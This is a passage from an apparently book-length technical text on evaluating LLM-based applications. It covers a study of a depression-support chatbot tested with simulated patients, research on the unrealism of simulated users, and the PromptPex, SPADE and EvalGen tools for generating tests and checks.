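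The table is less encouraging than "thirteen of 14" suggests. The third component in the table exceeds the threshold by only 0.02 points, with a standard error of about 0.3, and it was unsatisfactory in more than a third of the sessions. The scores for explaining reinforcement also varied widely (standard deviation 2.30), which suggests that the chatbot explained the idea well in some sessions and hardly at all in others. For a chatbot that each patient will use only once, the share of bad sessions is more useful than the mean score.

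The chatbot also completed all seven phases in every session, according to the markers and stopping rules. But the chatbot writes the markers itself, and in two of the "complete" sessions it wrote them as instructed but didn't deliver the treatment. One artificial user asked broad questions about motivation, stress and social skills, and another kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question as it came and never returned to the plan.

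The clinicians praised the clear structure but found some sessions superficial. They mainly complained that the chatbot accepted almost anything users suggested. One user proposed an evening nap as an activity, and the chatbot added it to the plan without asking whether it was a good idea for them.

### From a low score to a new instruction

Kuhlmeier and colleagues used the scores and comments to propose four changes to the prompt. The clearest change is to the instructions on positive reinforcement. The old prompt in effect told the model to explain the concept, without specifying how much explanation was enough. The new version would tell the model to first define reinforcement with an analogy the user can relate to, then contrast natural rewards with self-chosen ones using concrete examples, and then check that the user has understood before moving on.

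A fixed form would replace the vague advice to watch one's mood. Users would record each activity, when it took place, their mood before and after it on a scale from 0 to 10, and anything they noticed. A new rule would cover unsuitable rewards. If a user suggests food, the chatbot would accept the idea but also ask for a non-food alternative. Another rule would have the chatbot briefly acknowledge off-topic questions and then return to the plan.

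Some evidence in the study supports this approach. Mood assessment, which the prompt already broke into small steps, got the highest score. But that may also be because asking for a number is easier than explaining a psychological concept. Kuhlmeier and colleagues call the revisions hypotheses, and they haven't reported a second round of ratings.

The rule about food also shows the limits of fixing faults one by one, since it would not have caught the evening nap. A prompt with a rule for every unsuitable idea in the 48 transcripts would be manually overfitted to them. Rerunning the same artificial users after a revision is a good way to find regressions, but the team would need new, held-out users to estimate how well the revised prompt works in general.

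It would also need more than one run per user. Kuhlmeier and colleagues generated each conversation once, at temperature 1, so they can't tell consistent faults from occasional ones. Five runs per user would produce 240 transcripts, which would take fifty clinicians to read at the pace of this study.

A further problem is that each session had only one rater. A licensed therapist rated 18 of the sessions a second time, and the two overall scores differed by 0.68 points on average. Their intraclass correlation was 0.55 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.80), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A low score for a session may therefore come from a strict rater. Strictness affects the ranking of components less, because every clinician scored all 14 and a strict one would tend to mark all of them down. So the study is better at showing which instruction to rewrite than which kind of patient the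 chatbot serves badly.

### Patients who make it easy

The clinicians also rated the artificial patients, giving them 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. They knew they were reading sessions with a chatbot but learned only afterwards that the patients were artificial too, although a question about authenticity may have made them suspicious. They found the background stories plausible but thought the patients showed too little resistance, especially when the chatbot asked for enjoyable activities. One clinician explained that real patients usually start by saying they don't know any.

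Even the characteristics that should have made simulated users difficult may not have done so. Kuhlmeier reports an average fidelity score of 4.52 for sessions with users who were closed to suggestions and 3.70 for sessions with open users, the opposite of what one would expect. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it may be chance. Still, nothing in the results indicates that describing a simulated user as closed to suggestions made the chatbot's job harder.

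Using GPT-4o for both roles probably contributed, since two copies of the same model are less likely to misunderstand each other. But a different model might not have been a better patient. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with people in acted and crowdsourced conversations. It tested seven models, not including GPT-4o, in two simulation systems. The people wrote 18 words per message on average, and the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319. At any point in the conversation, 30 to 50 percent of the people sent emotionally neutral messages, which the simulated patients almost never did after the first turn.

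The simulated patients also got better too fast. Hoang and colleagues sorted messages by therapeutic stage, from being stuck in a problem to seeing it in a new way. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the real people were still stuck, whereas the simulated patients had mostly begun to move on by about the third turn. Larger models weren't reliably more realistic. In a separate test, 20 mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choices matched the benchmark's ranking 92 percent of the time, though only for simulators at least four ranks apart.

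Simulated patients who always feel better when expected are a serious problem for testing a chatbot like Cady. Cady's introduction includes an instruction for users whose mood does not improve after the happy memory. If simulated users nearly always report an improvement, that instruction is rarely tested, and the chatbot can follow the good sample dialogue almost line by line. This could account for some of the high score for mood assessment.

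### Nine symptoms, one patient

The questionnaire check was a sensible precaution, but it tests less than it seems to. *The Average Patient* (2026) examined how 17 models, including GPT-4o, fill in the same questionnaire. Models that received only the label "mild" had a median total of 12. Kuhlmeier and colleagues would have counted that as moderate, so their check would have caught the mismatch.

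But a total score doesn't show which symptoms a patient has. One person can reach 12 with only four symptoms, all severe (3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and another with all nine in milder form (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2). The study measures how much two such patients differ by adding up the gaps between their answers, here 16 points. Among patients with totals from 15 to 24, two real people with the same total differed 3 to 8.6 times as much as two answer sheets from the same model. The models also reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 99 percent of cases, while only about half to three fifths of real people with the same scores did.

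Pretending to be ill doesn't by itself explain why the models so rarely answered "not at all". For a different questionnaire, on trauma, the study had data from students whom researchers had asked to fake an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often.

The models seem to give the typical answer for each symptom, which produces a patient who has all of them. Kira's vignette does the same, putting poor sleep, no appetite, poor concentration, guilt, worthlessness and suicidal thoughts in one paragraph. This is a weaker objection to a severe case than to a mild one, because a severe case needs many symptoms to reach a total of 20.

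*The Average Patient* also shows how such uniformity can hide a careless interviewer. In one test, an automated interviewer questioned simulated patients and judged which symptoms they had. With patients given only a severity level, a careful interviewer would score the same as one that ticked every box, because practically no symptom was absent. When the researchers gave the patients the symptom profiles of real survey respondents, the interviewer was right about 96 to 98 percent of symptoms, while ticking every box would have scored 81 percent. Real profiles restored half to two thirds of the natural variation in the interviews. On the questionnaire, adding a biography to a one-line description raised variation only from 16 to 23 percent of the real level, and larger models did not reliably help.

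### When real conversations are out of reach

Kuhlmeier and colleagues used simulation to protect patients. Other teams turn to it because the alternatives have failed. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, a small university team observed for twelve weeks. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. They wanted to record real consultations at the university's teaching centre, but recording would have meant extra work for the centre and might have made lecturers less willing to talk. They staged some consultations with four participants, but the transcripts were too few and took too much work to clean.

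So the developers reversed the roles, with a model playing a lecturer with a problem and 18 teaching experts typing advice to it. This produced more than 130 dialogues, which the developers considered enough for evaluation but not for fine-tuning (training a model further on examples), so they expanded the collection to 1,000 synthetic dialogues. They didn't have time to check these directly and assessed only the model they had trained on them.

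One engineer preferred typed dialogues because real ones contain short answers and fillers that someone has to remove. Hoang and colleagues found that simulated patients lacked much the same features. Removing these features makes sense when training a chatbot to give advice, but it would be a mistake in test data because real users will still send short answers.

An LLM judge rated the simulated lecturer's questions as good to excellent, using criteria a developer had written. The experts who answered them found that the problems kept repeating, and one of them could get through only two or three conversations at a time. As with the simulated patients, each conversation can look convincing while the set has too little variety. Most teams would check an artificial user by reading a sample of transcripts one by one, which is a poor way to notice this.

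The experts' patience was the scarcest resource. The developers had asked them to score the chatbot's replies too, but reading whole conversations and justifying every rating was so tedious that the developers took over. They reasoned that after three workshops with the experts they knew roughly how the experts would judge. Some experts were also uneasy about giving their "tips and tricks" to a system that might one day do their job. This was one team at one university, but the problem is general. Simulation makes it quick to produce conversations, but experts still need just as long to judge each one, which is also why Kuhlmeier and colleagues stopped at 48 sessions.

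### Differences between groups

There is good reason not to trust artificial users of different ages and genders to show whom the chatbot serves best. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models predict real people's survey answers from their demographic details, using one survey of Americans and another covering 63 countries. No model was more accurate than a lookup table that returned the most common answer among similar people. On the international survey, the models were between 11 and 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

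The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Chen and colleagues measured this with

η² = variation between groups / total variation,

which is 0 if the group says nothing about the answer and 1 if it settles it. Political views account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks. In the models' answers, the figure was as high as 67 percent. The more capable models were no better, and sometimes worse.

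This is compatible with *The Average Patient*, where the problem was too little difference between people. We would expect both results if a model answers as the typical member of whatever group the prompt names. Everyone within the group then gives nearly the same answers, which shrinks the total variation and raises η² even if the group averages are right. In these surveys the averages were also too far apart, typically by a factor of two or more.

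Chen and colleagues tested survey answers rather than conversations, and their models were given little beyond demographics, whereas Kuhlmeier's vignettes describe a whole life. The models also reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well when the prompt asked for probabilities. But if a team found that its chatbot worked worse for simulated teenage boys, the result might reflect how the simulating model portrays teenage boys more than how well the chatbot works.

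### Faults that show and faults that stay hidden

A chatbot's failures are more convincing when the simulated patient is easy than when the patient is difficult, while its successes are less convincing. If the chatbot doesn't explain reinforcement to someone who answers every question and agrees with every suggestion, it is unlikely to do better with someone who gives one-word replies. The simulated patients were therefore realistic enough to expose the chatbot's skipped explanations, vague instructions and readiness to accept any plan. A clinician can recognise these faults in the chatbot's own messages even if the patient seems unrealistic.

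Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, found a fault of this kind in a different component. They had models take part in online discussions while another model acted as facilitator, whose job was to step in when the discussion needed help. The facilitator kept intervening when there was no need. The simulated participants also had flaws, including that they tended not to skip turns, but interrupting a discussion that is going well would be a fault with human participants too. Finding it in simulation saved the cost of recruiting people for an experiment that the fault would have spoiled.

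Testing can miss faults that appear only when a user does something awkward. The team discovered that the chatbot couldn't return to its plan because two of the 48 artificial users happened to be persistent. With a slightly different sample, they might have missed it. Developers who want to know how a chatbot handles silence, sarcasm or refusal should write artificial users who behave that way for the entire conversation, and check the transcripts to make sure that they did.

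The clinicians rated the chatbot's messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety, and 44 of the 48 sessions got the top mark, but these scores are evidence only about ordinary exchanges. No session triggered the crisis instruction, probably the most important one in the prompt. Twelve of the artificial users were severely depressed, and the severe descriptions included suicidal thoughts, but none of the users mentioned such thoughts to the chatbot. The users had passed the questionnaire check for severity, but this did not ensure that the symptom would come up in conversation.

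Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend scripted users for this purpose. Such a user would move from vague hopelessness to an explicit statement about suicide, and the testers would decide beforehand at which message the chatbot must refer the user to emergency help. Other scripts would cover self-harm, abuse and signs of psychosis. A fixed script lacks the natural flow that made artificial users attractive, but it guarantees that the dangerous sentence appears, so a program or a clinician can check whether the referral came too late.

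## Generating test cases from the prompt itself: PromptPex

The crisis scripts that Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend depend on a clinician who knows which sentences are dangerous. Many components do a narrower job, and their prompts already state much of what a tester should check, in instructions such as "reply with exactly one word". PromptPex, a tool from Microsoft Research, automatically turns these instructions into test cases (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, *PromptPex*, 2025). Developers can also run its steps from GitHub's command line (GitHub, *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator*, 2025).

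### From a prompt to a test

The paper's running example is a prompt for part-of-speech tagging. Given a sentence and one word from it, the model must return one of 36 tags for that word, such as NN for a singular noun or JJ for an adjective. It should return "Unknown" if none of the tags fits, and "CantAnswer" if it is unable to tag the word.

PromptPex first has a language model read this prompt and write an input specification, a list of what counts as a valid input. In this example, the specification requires a natural-language sentence and a single word from that sentence.

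The model then extracts the output rules, which describe what the output must look like. There are four here: the output is only the tag, without formatting; the tag comes from the list; a word that fits no tag gets "Unknown"; and a word that the model can't tag for any other reason gets "CantAnswer". Developers can edit both lists, for example to add a requirement that the surrounding software imposes but the prompt leaves out.

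Next, the model writes an inverse rule for each output rule, describing an output that would break it. Another request produces several test inputs for every rule and every inverse rule, using the input specification to keep them valid. One such chain looks like this:

| Step | Part-of-speech example |
|---|---|
| Output rule | The output is only the tag |
| Inverse rule | The output is the tag together with the name of the part of speech |
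| Test | A sentence with the target word "Play", which can take different tags in different contexts |

The inversion helps because the test generator isn't told that the rule has been inverted. It looks for a valid input for which the bad output would be natural, and such inputs are more likely to cause the mistake. A model is unlikely to add anything to the tag for "carefully", but it may return two tags for "Play", which can be a noun or a verb.

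Finally, PromptPex runs the tests on as many models as the developer chooses, and an LLM judge decides whether each output complies with the prompt. Each test stays linked to its rule, so a developer who deletes a rule can find its tests. The developer can keep the rest and rerun them after every edit to catch regressions.

Any of these steps can go wrong, as examples in Microsoft's *PromptPex* documentation show. The inverse given for the "only the tag" rule still forbids additional text, so it doesn't reverse the rule. A comment describes the word "such" in "This is such a unique perspective" as a test of the "Unknown" case, but the standard tag for "such" before "a" is predeterminer, which is on the list of tags.

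The documentation also includes a demonstration on a prompt that rates customers' conversations with a chatbot. Three of its 12 tests have text in the wrong fields. In one, the customer asks "Where is my refund" and the chatbot answers "you idiot?", apparently because the software split the customer's sentence at a comma. A developer would notice these errors by reading the tests, which takes a few minutes for a suite this size.

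### Gaps in the prompt

The extracted lists are useful even if the developer never runs a test, because they show how a model has interpreted the parts of the task that the prompt leaves unspecified. The part-of-speech prompt doesn't mention compound words such as "ice cream", yet the specification allows only single words. A developer who wanted to allow compounds can add a sentence saying so.

Sharma and colleagues found similar gaps in other prompts. One prompt is for listing the companies, people and topics in a text. The extracted rules require every label to appear even if there is nothing to list under it, but the prompt doesn't specify this. Another prompt is for turning a user's description into a prompt for an image generator, and it limits "each description" to 80 words. The extracted lists were unclear about whether the limit applied to the user's text or the model's, and a careful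 human reader might also be unsure.

This works less well for contradictions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could use the rules to spot conflicts, but they report finding none because their prompts were well formed. But some of those prompts do contain conflicts. One asks the model to wrap every sentence of a paragraph in its own HTML tag and also to produce at least three tags, and these instructions conflict when the paragraph has only two sentences. Another asks for simpler, more conversational sentences, but its sample answer changes "a curious cat" to "an inquisitive feline". PromptPex is unlikely to catch the second conflict, because its extraction step tells the model not to write rules that apply only to an example.

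Even the part-of-speech prompt has two conditions that overlap. If a word fits none of the tags, the model is also unable to tag it, so "Unknown" and "CantAnswer" are both defensible. The extracted rules repeat these conditions almost unchanged, so a developer still has to check whether two rules could apply at once.

### Compliance without correctness

PromptPex tests whether outputs comply with the prompt, because it has no reliable answer key. The judge receives the original prompt and the output, but not the input, and is instructed to ignore any requirement it would need the input to check.

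This severely limits what the tests can catch. If a model labels "aura" as a verb, the output still complies because it is a single tag from the list. A component that replied "CantAnswer" to every question would get a perfect score. Of the four output rules in the example, the judge can fully check only the one about extra text. It can check that a tag is on the list, but not that it is the right tag, and it can't tell whether "Unknown" was correct. A test written to provoke a wrong "Unknown" can therefore fail only if the model also gets the format wrong.

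Format is still worth testing for a component in a chain. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag, and that even the much stronger gpt-oss sometimes added its reasoning. They trace the added reasoning to an ambiguity in "Return only the part of speech tag", which a model can read as asking for the tag instead of the full name, without ruling out an explanation.

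According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can now go further than the published experiment by having a chosen model write expected answers, or by defining their own measures that show the judge the input. But an expected answer written by a model is not necessarily correct, as the example with "such" shows. The SPADE and EvalGen papers examine the separate question of whether an LLM judge's verdicts can be trusted.

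### Which tests count as good

Sharma and colleagues evaluated PromptPex on 22 prompts and four open models: gpt-oss, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They also wrote a baseline generator, which skips rule extraction and uses a single prompt to request valid, varied and challenging tests. They revised the baseline several times to make the comparison fair, and the same judge assessed the outputs for both sets of tests.

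The PromptPex paper counted a test as better if it made more models produce non-compliant output, because a failed test points to something the developer can fix. On this measure, PromptPex beat the baseline on average for all four models, and its advantage was particularly clear for gpt-oss, the strongest of them. For every model, tests from inverse rules caused more failures than tests from the rules themselves.

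An earlier version of the paper, with eight prompts and GPT-4o-mini in place of gpt-oss, gives average failure rates in percent:

| Model | All PromptPex tests | Baseline tests | PromptPex, from rules | PromptPex, from inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 13 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 28 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 51 | 50 | 48 | 56 |

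The results behind these averages vary a lot between prompts. On the part-of-speech prompt, the baseline's tests caused more failures than PromptPex's with Qwen2.5 (7 percent against 2) and with Llama 3.2 (98 against 90). The percentages are consistent with a suite of 42 tests, so the Qwen2.5 result would be three failures against one. In the current version, the researchers ran each test once per model at temperature 1, so differences of this size could easily be noise. The documentation now gives two runs per test as the default, which is better but still few.

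Counting failures is a reasonable way to compare two generators on the same prompt, but it has a serious weakness as a measure of test quality, because unfair or garbled inputs and mistakes by the judge can also raise the score. Sharma and colleagues guard against invalid inputs by having a model compare each test with the input specification, and nearly all the tests passed this check. But a model also wrote that specification, and the tests were written to fit it.

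The measure also counts the same fault repeatedly. Llama 3.2 fails 90 percent of the part-of-speech tests, most likely because it can't keep to the format, and a developer would learn that from the first three failures. The measure gives no credit to a test that every current model passes, even though that test may later catch a regression.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) uses a better pair of measures for tests of ordinary programs. It counts how many faulty programs fail at least one test and how many correct programs the tests wrongly reject. A separate, hand-written test suite determines which programs are correct. To do the same for a prompt, a team would need outputs that people had already marked as right or wrong.

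### How closely the rules match the prompt

Tests generated from rules are only as good as the rules, so Sharma and colleagues checked the extraction in two ways. In one, a judge found that the original prompt supported 89 percent of the rules on average. Most of the unsupported rules came from a prompt that sorts news articles into four categories. It doesn't specify whether the model may add an explanation or what to do with an article that fits two categories, so the extracting model supplied its own rules. Such rules are useful as questions for the developer, but tests based on them are unfair because they penalise a model for breaking rules it wasn't given.

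The second check, specification agreement, looks for rules that the extraction missed. The researchers condensed the original prompt to a short statement of its purpose, added the extracted rules, and ran this rebuilt prompt and the original on the baseline's tests. If the rules capture everything important, both prompts should fail about equally often. The researchers compared the failure rates by cosine similarity,

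cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

where a and b are the lists of failure rates for the two prompts, presumably with one entry per model. The average was 96.8 percent, or 99.9 percent without a prompt for writing in Shakespeare's style.

These figures are less conclusive than they sound, because cosine similarity compares the pattern of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. If the original prompt failed on 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the tests with four models, and the rebuilt prompt on 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, the similarity would be 100 percent even though the rebuilt prompt failed twice as often. The measure also misses cases where two prompts fail equally often but on different inputs.

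Sharma and colleagues expanded the evaluation from eight prompts to 22 when they revised the paper in February 2026, but the 89, 96.8 and 99.9 percent figures and the two exceptional prompts are the same in both versions. The figures probably still describe the original eight prompts, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Requirements that the author forgot

Suppose a customer writes to the energy supplier that she can smell gas. The router's prompt offers only the labels "billing", "outage", "moving" and "other", because its author didn't think of emergencies. PromptPex would extract the four labels as a rule and might generate a message about a gas leak. If the router answered "other", the test would pass. Even perfect extraction wouldn't catch the problem, because the missing requirement isn't in the prompt. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the tool lists vague prompts as a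 limitation and advises users to write clear ones, but that wouldn't help here, because the router's prompt is already clear about its four labels.

Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much this kind of omission matters in code generation. They had Claude models write short Python functions from brief descriptions that left out awkward cases. Another Claude model then wrote tests, and failed tests led to repairs. In one condition, the tester had only the description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also had a full specification, with one test for each rule. The repaired code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the tester had the specification.

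The specification helped because of its content. The tester caught 27 of the 30 bugs when it received the specification as a plain paragraph and all 30 when it received a checklist. It caught only two when it had no specification but first planned which cases to test. Doubling the number of tests written from the description alone also barely helped.

A prompt is like the brief description, so extracting rules from it is closer to planning from the description than to having the specification. The comparison has limits, because Haeri and Ghelichi tested code and chose descriptions that hid edge cases. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the specification made no difference. But most prompts for components are probably closer to the incomplete descriptions, since people write them quickly and in ordinary language.

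Some of the rules should therefore come from outside the prompt, such as from complaint-handling regulations, the safety team's list of emergencies or past tickets. PromptPex lets developers add their own rules before it generates tests. A newer Microsoft tool, ASSERT, starts from a written description of the desired behaviour. According to Microsoft, developers and policy experts can revise a draft list of permitted and forbidden behaviours before the tool writes any tests. Someone who knows about gas leaks then has a chance to notice that the list omits them.

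ASSERT can also generate whole conversations. The PromptPex experiments excluded conversational prompts because PromptPex treats each output as independent of earlier ones. PromptPex therefore could not have tested Cady, whose worst failures developed over many messages. Microsoft's successor to PromptPex, Agent-Pex, extends the rule-based approach to the recorded steps of AI agents.

### Valid questions that are too easy

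Even with a complete list of rules, a team's test inputs may be easier than real ones. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers mostly judge model-written data by whether it improves another model's performance, and less often examine the data itself. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines the data itself, using GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written reading benchmarks.

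One benchmark, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands negation. A passage might describe a fire that destroyed most of a man's belongings but not his guitar, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, so the answer changes. The other benchmark, DROP, has questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage.

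To get valid questions, the researchers wrote new prompts, because the instructions originally written for human workers gave poor results. They had the model produce eight candidate questions per passage and used further model calls to filter them. For DROP, their final prompt produced valid questions for all 16 passages in a small check but only 88.7 percent in a sample of 100, which looks like the result of manual overfitting. For CondaQA, the final figure was 72.8 percent. Adding a list of reasoning types with examples had improved the questions for DROP, but a similar list made them much worse for CondaQA.

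Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared the model's items with the human ones, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's items more often in five of the six categories, though sometimes by tiny margins. Gill and colleagues think this is because the model's items were simpler and followed the guidelines more strictly, while human writers interpreted them more freely.

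The same items were easier for models to answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of the answer match the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
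| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model scored at least 16 points higher on the generated questions. The differences on CondaQA were smaller and less consistent. When Gill and colleagues required a model to answer correctly for a passage and all its edited versions, Llama-3.3 did worse on the generated set (36.4 percent against 51.2). The order of the models also changed. A team choosing a model by the generated CondaQA questions would have picked GPT-4o, which came last on the human-written ones. The samples were small, so part of this change may be due to chance.

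The comparison is somewhat unfair to the generated questions, because DROP's creators accepted only questions that an older model could not answer. Gill and colleagues used no such filter, and they dropped generated questions if fewer than two of three people agreed on the answer, which probably removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. Flaws in the original questions can't explain most of the gap on DROP, because people score 96.4 on it. In this study, a careful human process produced harder tests than a careful process with one 2024 model, but the difference may come from how the questions were selected as much as from who wrote them. A newer model might write harder questions, but a team would have to measure their difficulty, because the reviewers in this study liked the easier ones.

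### When a prompt passes

A developer whose prompt passes 98 percent of a generated suite should therefore not expect 98 percent on real messages. The score shows that the outputs usually comply with the known rules on model-generated inputs. Real customers write about two problems at once, leave out the important detail and make typing errors, so the pass rate may drop on their messages. As with Cady's easy patients, failures on the generated tests are more informative than passes.

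PromptPex's inverse rules are meant to make tests harder, unlike Gill and colleagues' prompts, so its suites may suffer less from this problem. Nobody has compared those suites with real inputs, though. A team with even a hundred real messages could label them by hand, run the prompt on them and on the generated tests, and score both the same way. If the router got 98 percent of the generated messages right but only 85 percent of the real ones, the team should use the 85 percent figure to decide whether to release and keep the generated suite for catching regressions. PromptPex also accepts sample inputs for its generator to imitate, so the team could supply some of the real messages that the router got wrong, as long as it held others back for testing.

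## Building the checks that score a prompt: SPADE and EvalGen

After running a prompt on its test inputs, a team still has to find out which outputs are good. For free text, developers often write a set of checks, each of which passes or fails an output on a single point. A check can be ordinary code, such as a function that counts words, or a yes-or-no question to an LLM judge, such as whether a reply is polite. PromptPex's standard judge tests only whether an output complies with the prompt, so a team has to build its own checks for anything else. Two research systems from 2024, SPADE and EvalGen, help developers build checks, and both compare the checks with human grades before anyone relies on them.

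### Checks from old edits

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses developers' edits to a prompt as a record of many of the faults they have seen. In the paper's example, a streaming service's prompt asks for a note on why a user should watch a certain film. The third version adds that the note should be concise, the fourth limits it to 100 words, and the seventh forbids any mention of race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes. Developers typically add such lines after seeing a bad output, but the model may still fail to follow them occasionally, so each line is worth a check.

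The researchers first sorted the edits to 19 prompts from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software on language models. About 35 percent of the edits concerned structure, such as the output format, and the rest concerned content, such as phrases to include or avoid. SPADE prompts GPT-4 with each edit and these categories to generate criteria in plain language. In a second request, GPT-4 writes Python functions that test the criteria. A vague criterion such as "concise" can lead to several functions: one might allow at most three sentences, another at most 25 words, and a third might use a judge to decide whether the text is concise. SPADE goes through every edit, not just the final prompt, partly because developers delete instructions to save money while still expecting the same behaviour.

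Some of the resulting checks are useless. People ran a public trial version on their own prompts more than 2,000 times, and it did poorly on instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas", for which GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the reply for phrases like "unrelated". An off-topic reply would rarely contain such phrases.

### Choosing a few checks out of many

A long edit history produces far too many checks to use together. SPADE generated 106 candidate checks from the 16 versions of one prompt for suggesting outfits. An output counts as good only if it passes every check, so a single broken check can reject every output, as happened when the researchers tried using them all.

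SPADE selects checks with the help of outputs that people have labelled good or bad. It uses two measures:

coverage = bad outputs that at least one check rejects / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that at least one check rejects / all good outputs

The false failure rate is a false alarm rate, and 1 minus the coverage is the missed-fault rate, the share of bad outputs that pass every check. In the main experiment, SPADE searched for the smallest set of checks that caught at least 60 percent of the bad outputs and rejected at most 25 percent of the good ones.

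With few labels, the smallest set of checks tends to be too small. If no labelled reply exceeds 200 words, for example, SPADE will drop a check for that limit, although a later reply may break it. A second version therefore tries to keep every check that might catch something the others can't. GPT-4 decides which checks are redundant. If one check requires a list with at least two items, for instance, a check that the output is a list adds nothing. Two of the researchers reviewed these decisions and found 82 percent correct on average.

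The researchers compared both versions against a simple filter that drops a check only if it rejects too many good outputs on its own. The table shows the total number of checks and the average rates across nine prompts.

| Method | Checks kept (of 416) | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| SPADE, smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| SPADE, keeping non-redundant checks | 168 | 93% | 10% |

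The simple filter does badly because false alarms add up. For the outfit prompt, it kept 67 checks that were each within the 25 percent limit, but together they rejected 88 percent of the good outputs.

These results probably overstate how well SPADE works, because Shankar and colleagues chose the checks and measured them on the same outputs, about 75 per prompt. Testing on held-out outputs would have measured how many new faults the checks catch. SPADE also shares a limit with PromptPex, since a prompt's edit history reflects only the faults that somebody noticed.

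### Grading while the checks are being written

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, in which developers first state which criteria they care about and then grade outputs. SPADE has no step where developers state their criteria.

GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, the developer chooses between code and an LLM judge, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. This takes a while, so EvalGen uses the time to show the developer outputs to mark with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It alternates between outputs that look bad according to the candidate checks and outputs that look good, so that the developer sees some of each. It then keeps the candidate for each criterion that agrees best with the grades, as measured by

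alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F),

where C is the coverage and F the false failure rate. The score is high only if a check catches most bad outputs and also spares most good ones. A final "report card" shows the developer how well each check did.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks. In the first, GPT-3.5 had to extract information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. Both systems caught 9 of the 27 bad outputs and rejected 10 percent of the good ones, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. In the second task, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 product descriptions. EvalGen caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions with four checks, and SPADE caught 24 with nine. Both rejected 39 percent of the good descriptions.

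EvalGen did this with 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all the labels. But EvalGen had its own advantage, because the researchers chose its criteria and two of them had graded every output, so they presumably knew what tended to go wrong. Neither system was good enough to work unsupervised. Checks that miss two thirds of the bad medical outputs are a poor safeguard when one of the common faults is leaking personal information. Sixteen grades are also very few, since if eight of the graded outputs are bad, each one shifts a check's measured coverage by 12.5 percentage points.

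### Criteria drift

In one study, nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, most of them working on a prompt that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They liked EvalGen as a starting point, but their ratings of whether the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

One reason was that the participants kept changing their minds about what a good output was, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out many of their criteria by grading. Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one. One participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into plain "Nike", and had to decide whether a rule against hashtags covered this. "I think it's hard to know until you see it,"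 the participant said. Two others had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that it was enough if most were.

A team therefore can't finish its rubric before reading any outputs. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first, which is sensible, but the rubric will still need to change later because a revised prompt or a new model will produce new kinds of faults. When the rubric changes, the team should regrade its earlier outputs, or the grades will mix two standards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

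Drift doesn't always improve the criteria. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't follow it. A team can guard against the second possibility by writing down why it changed a criterion and asking someone who hasn't read the outputs whether the reason is good.

### How a judge can agree 91 percent of the time and miss most faults

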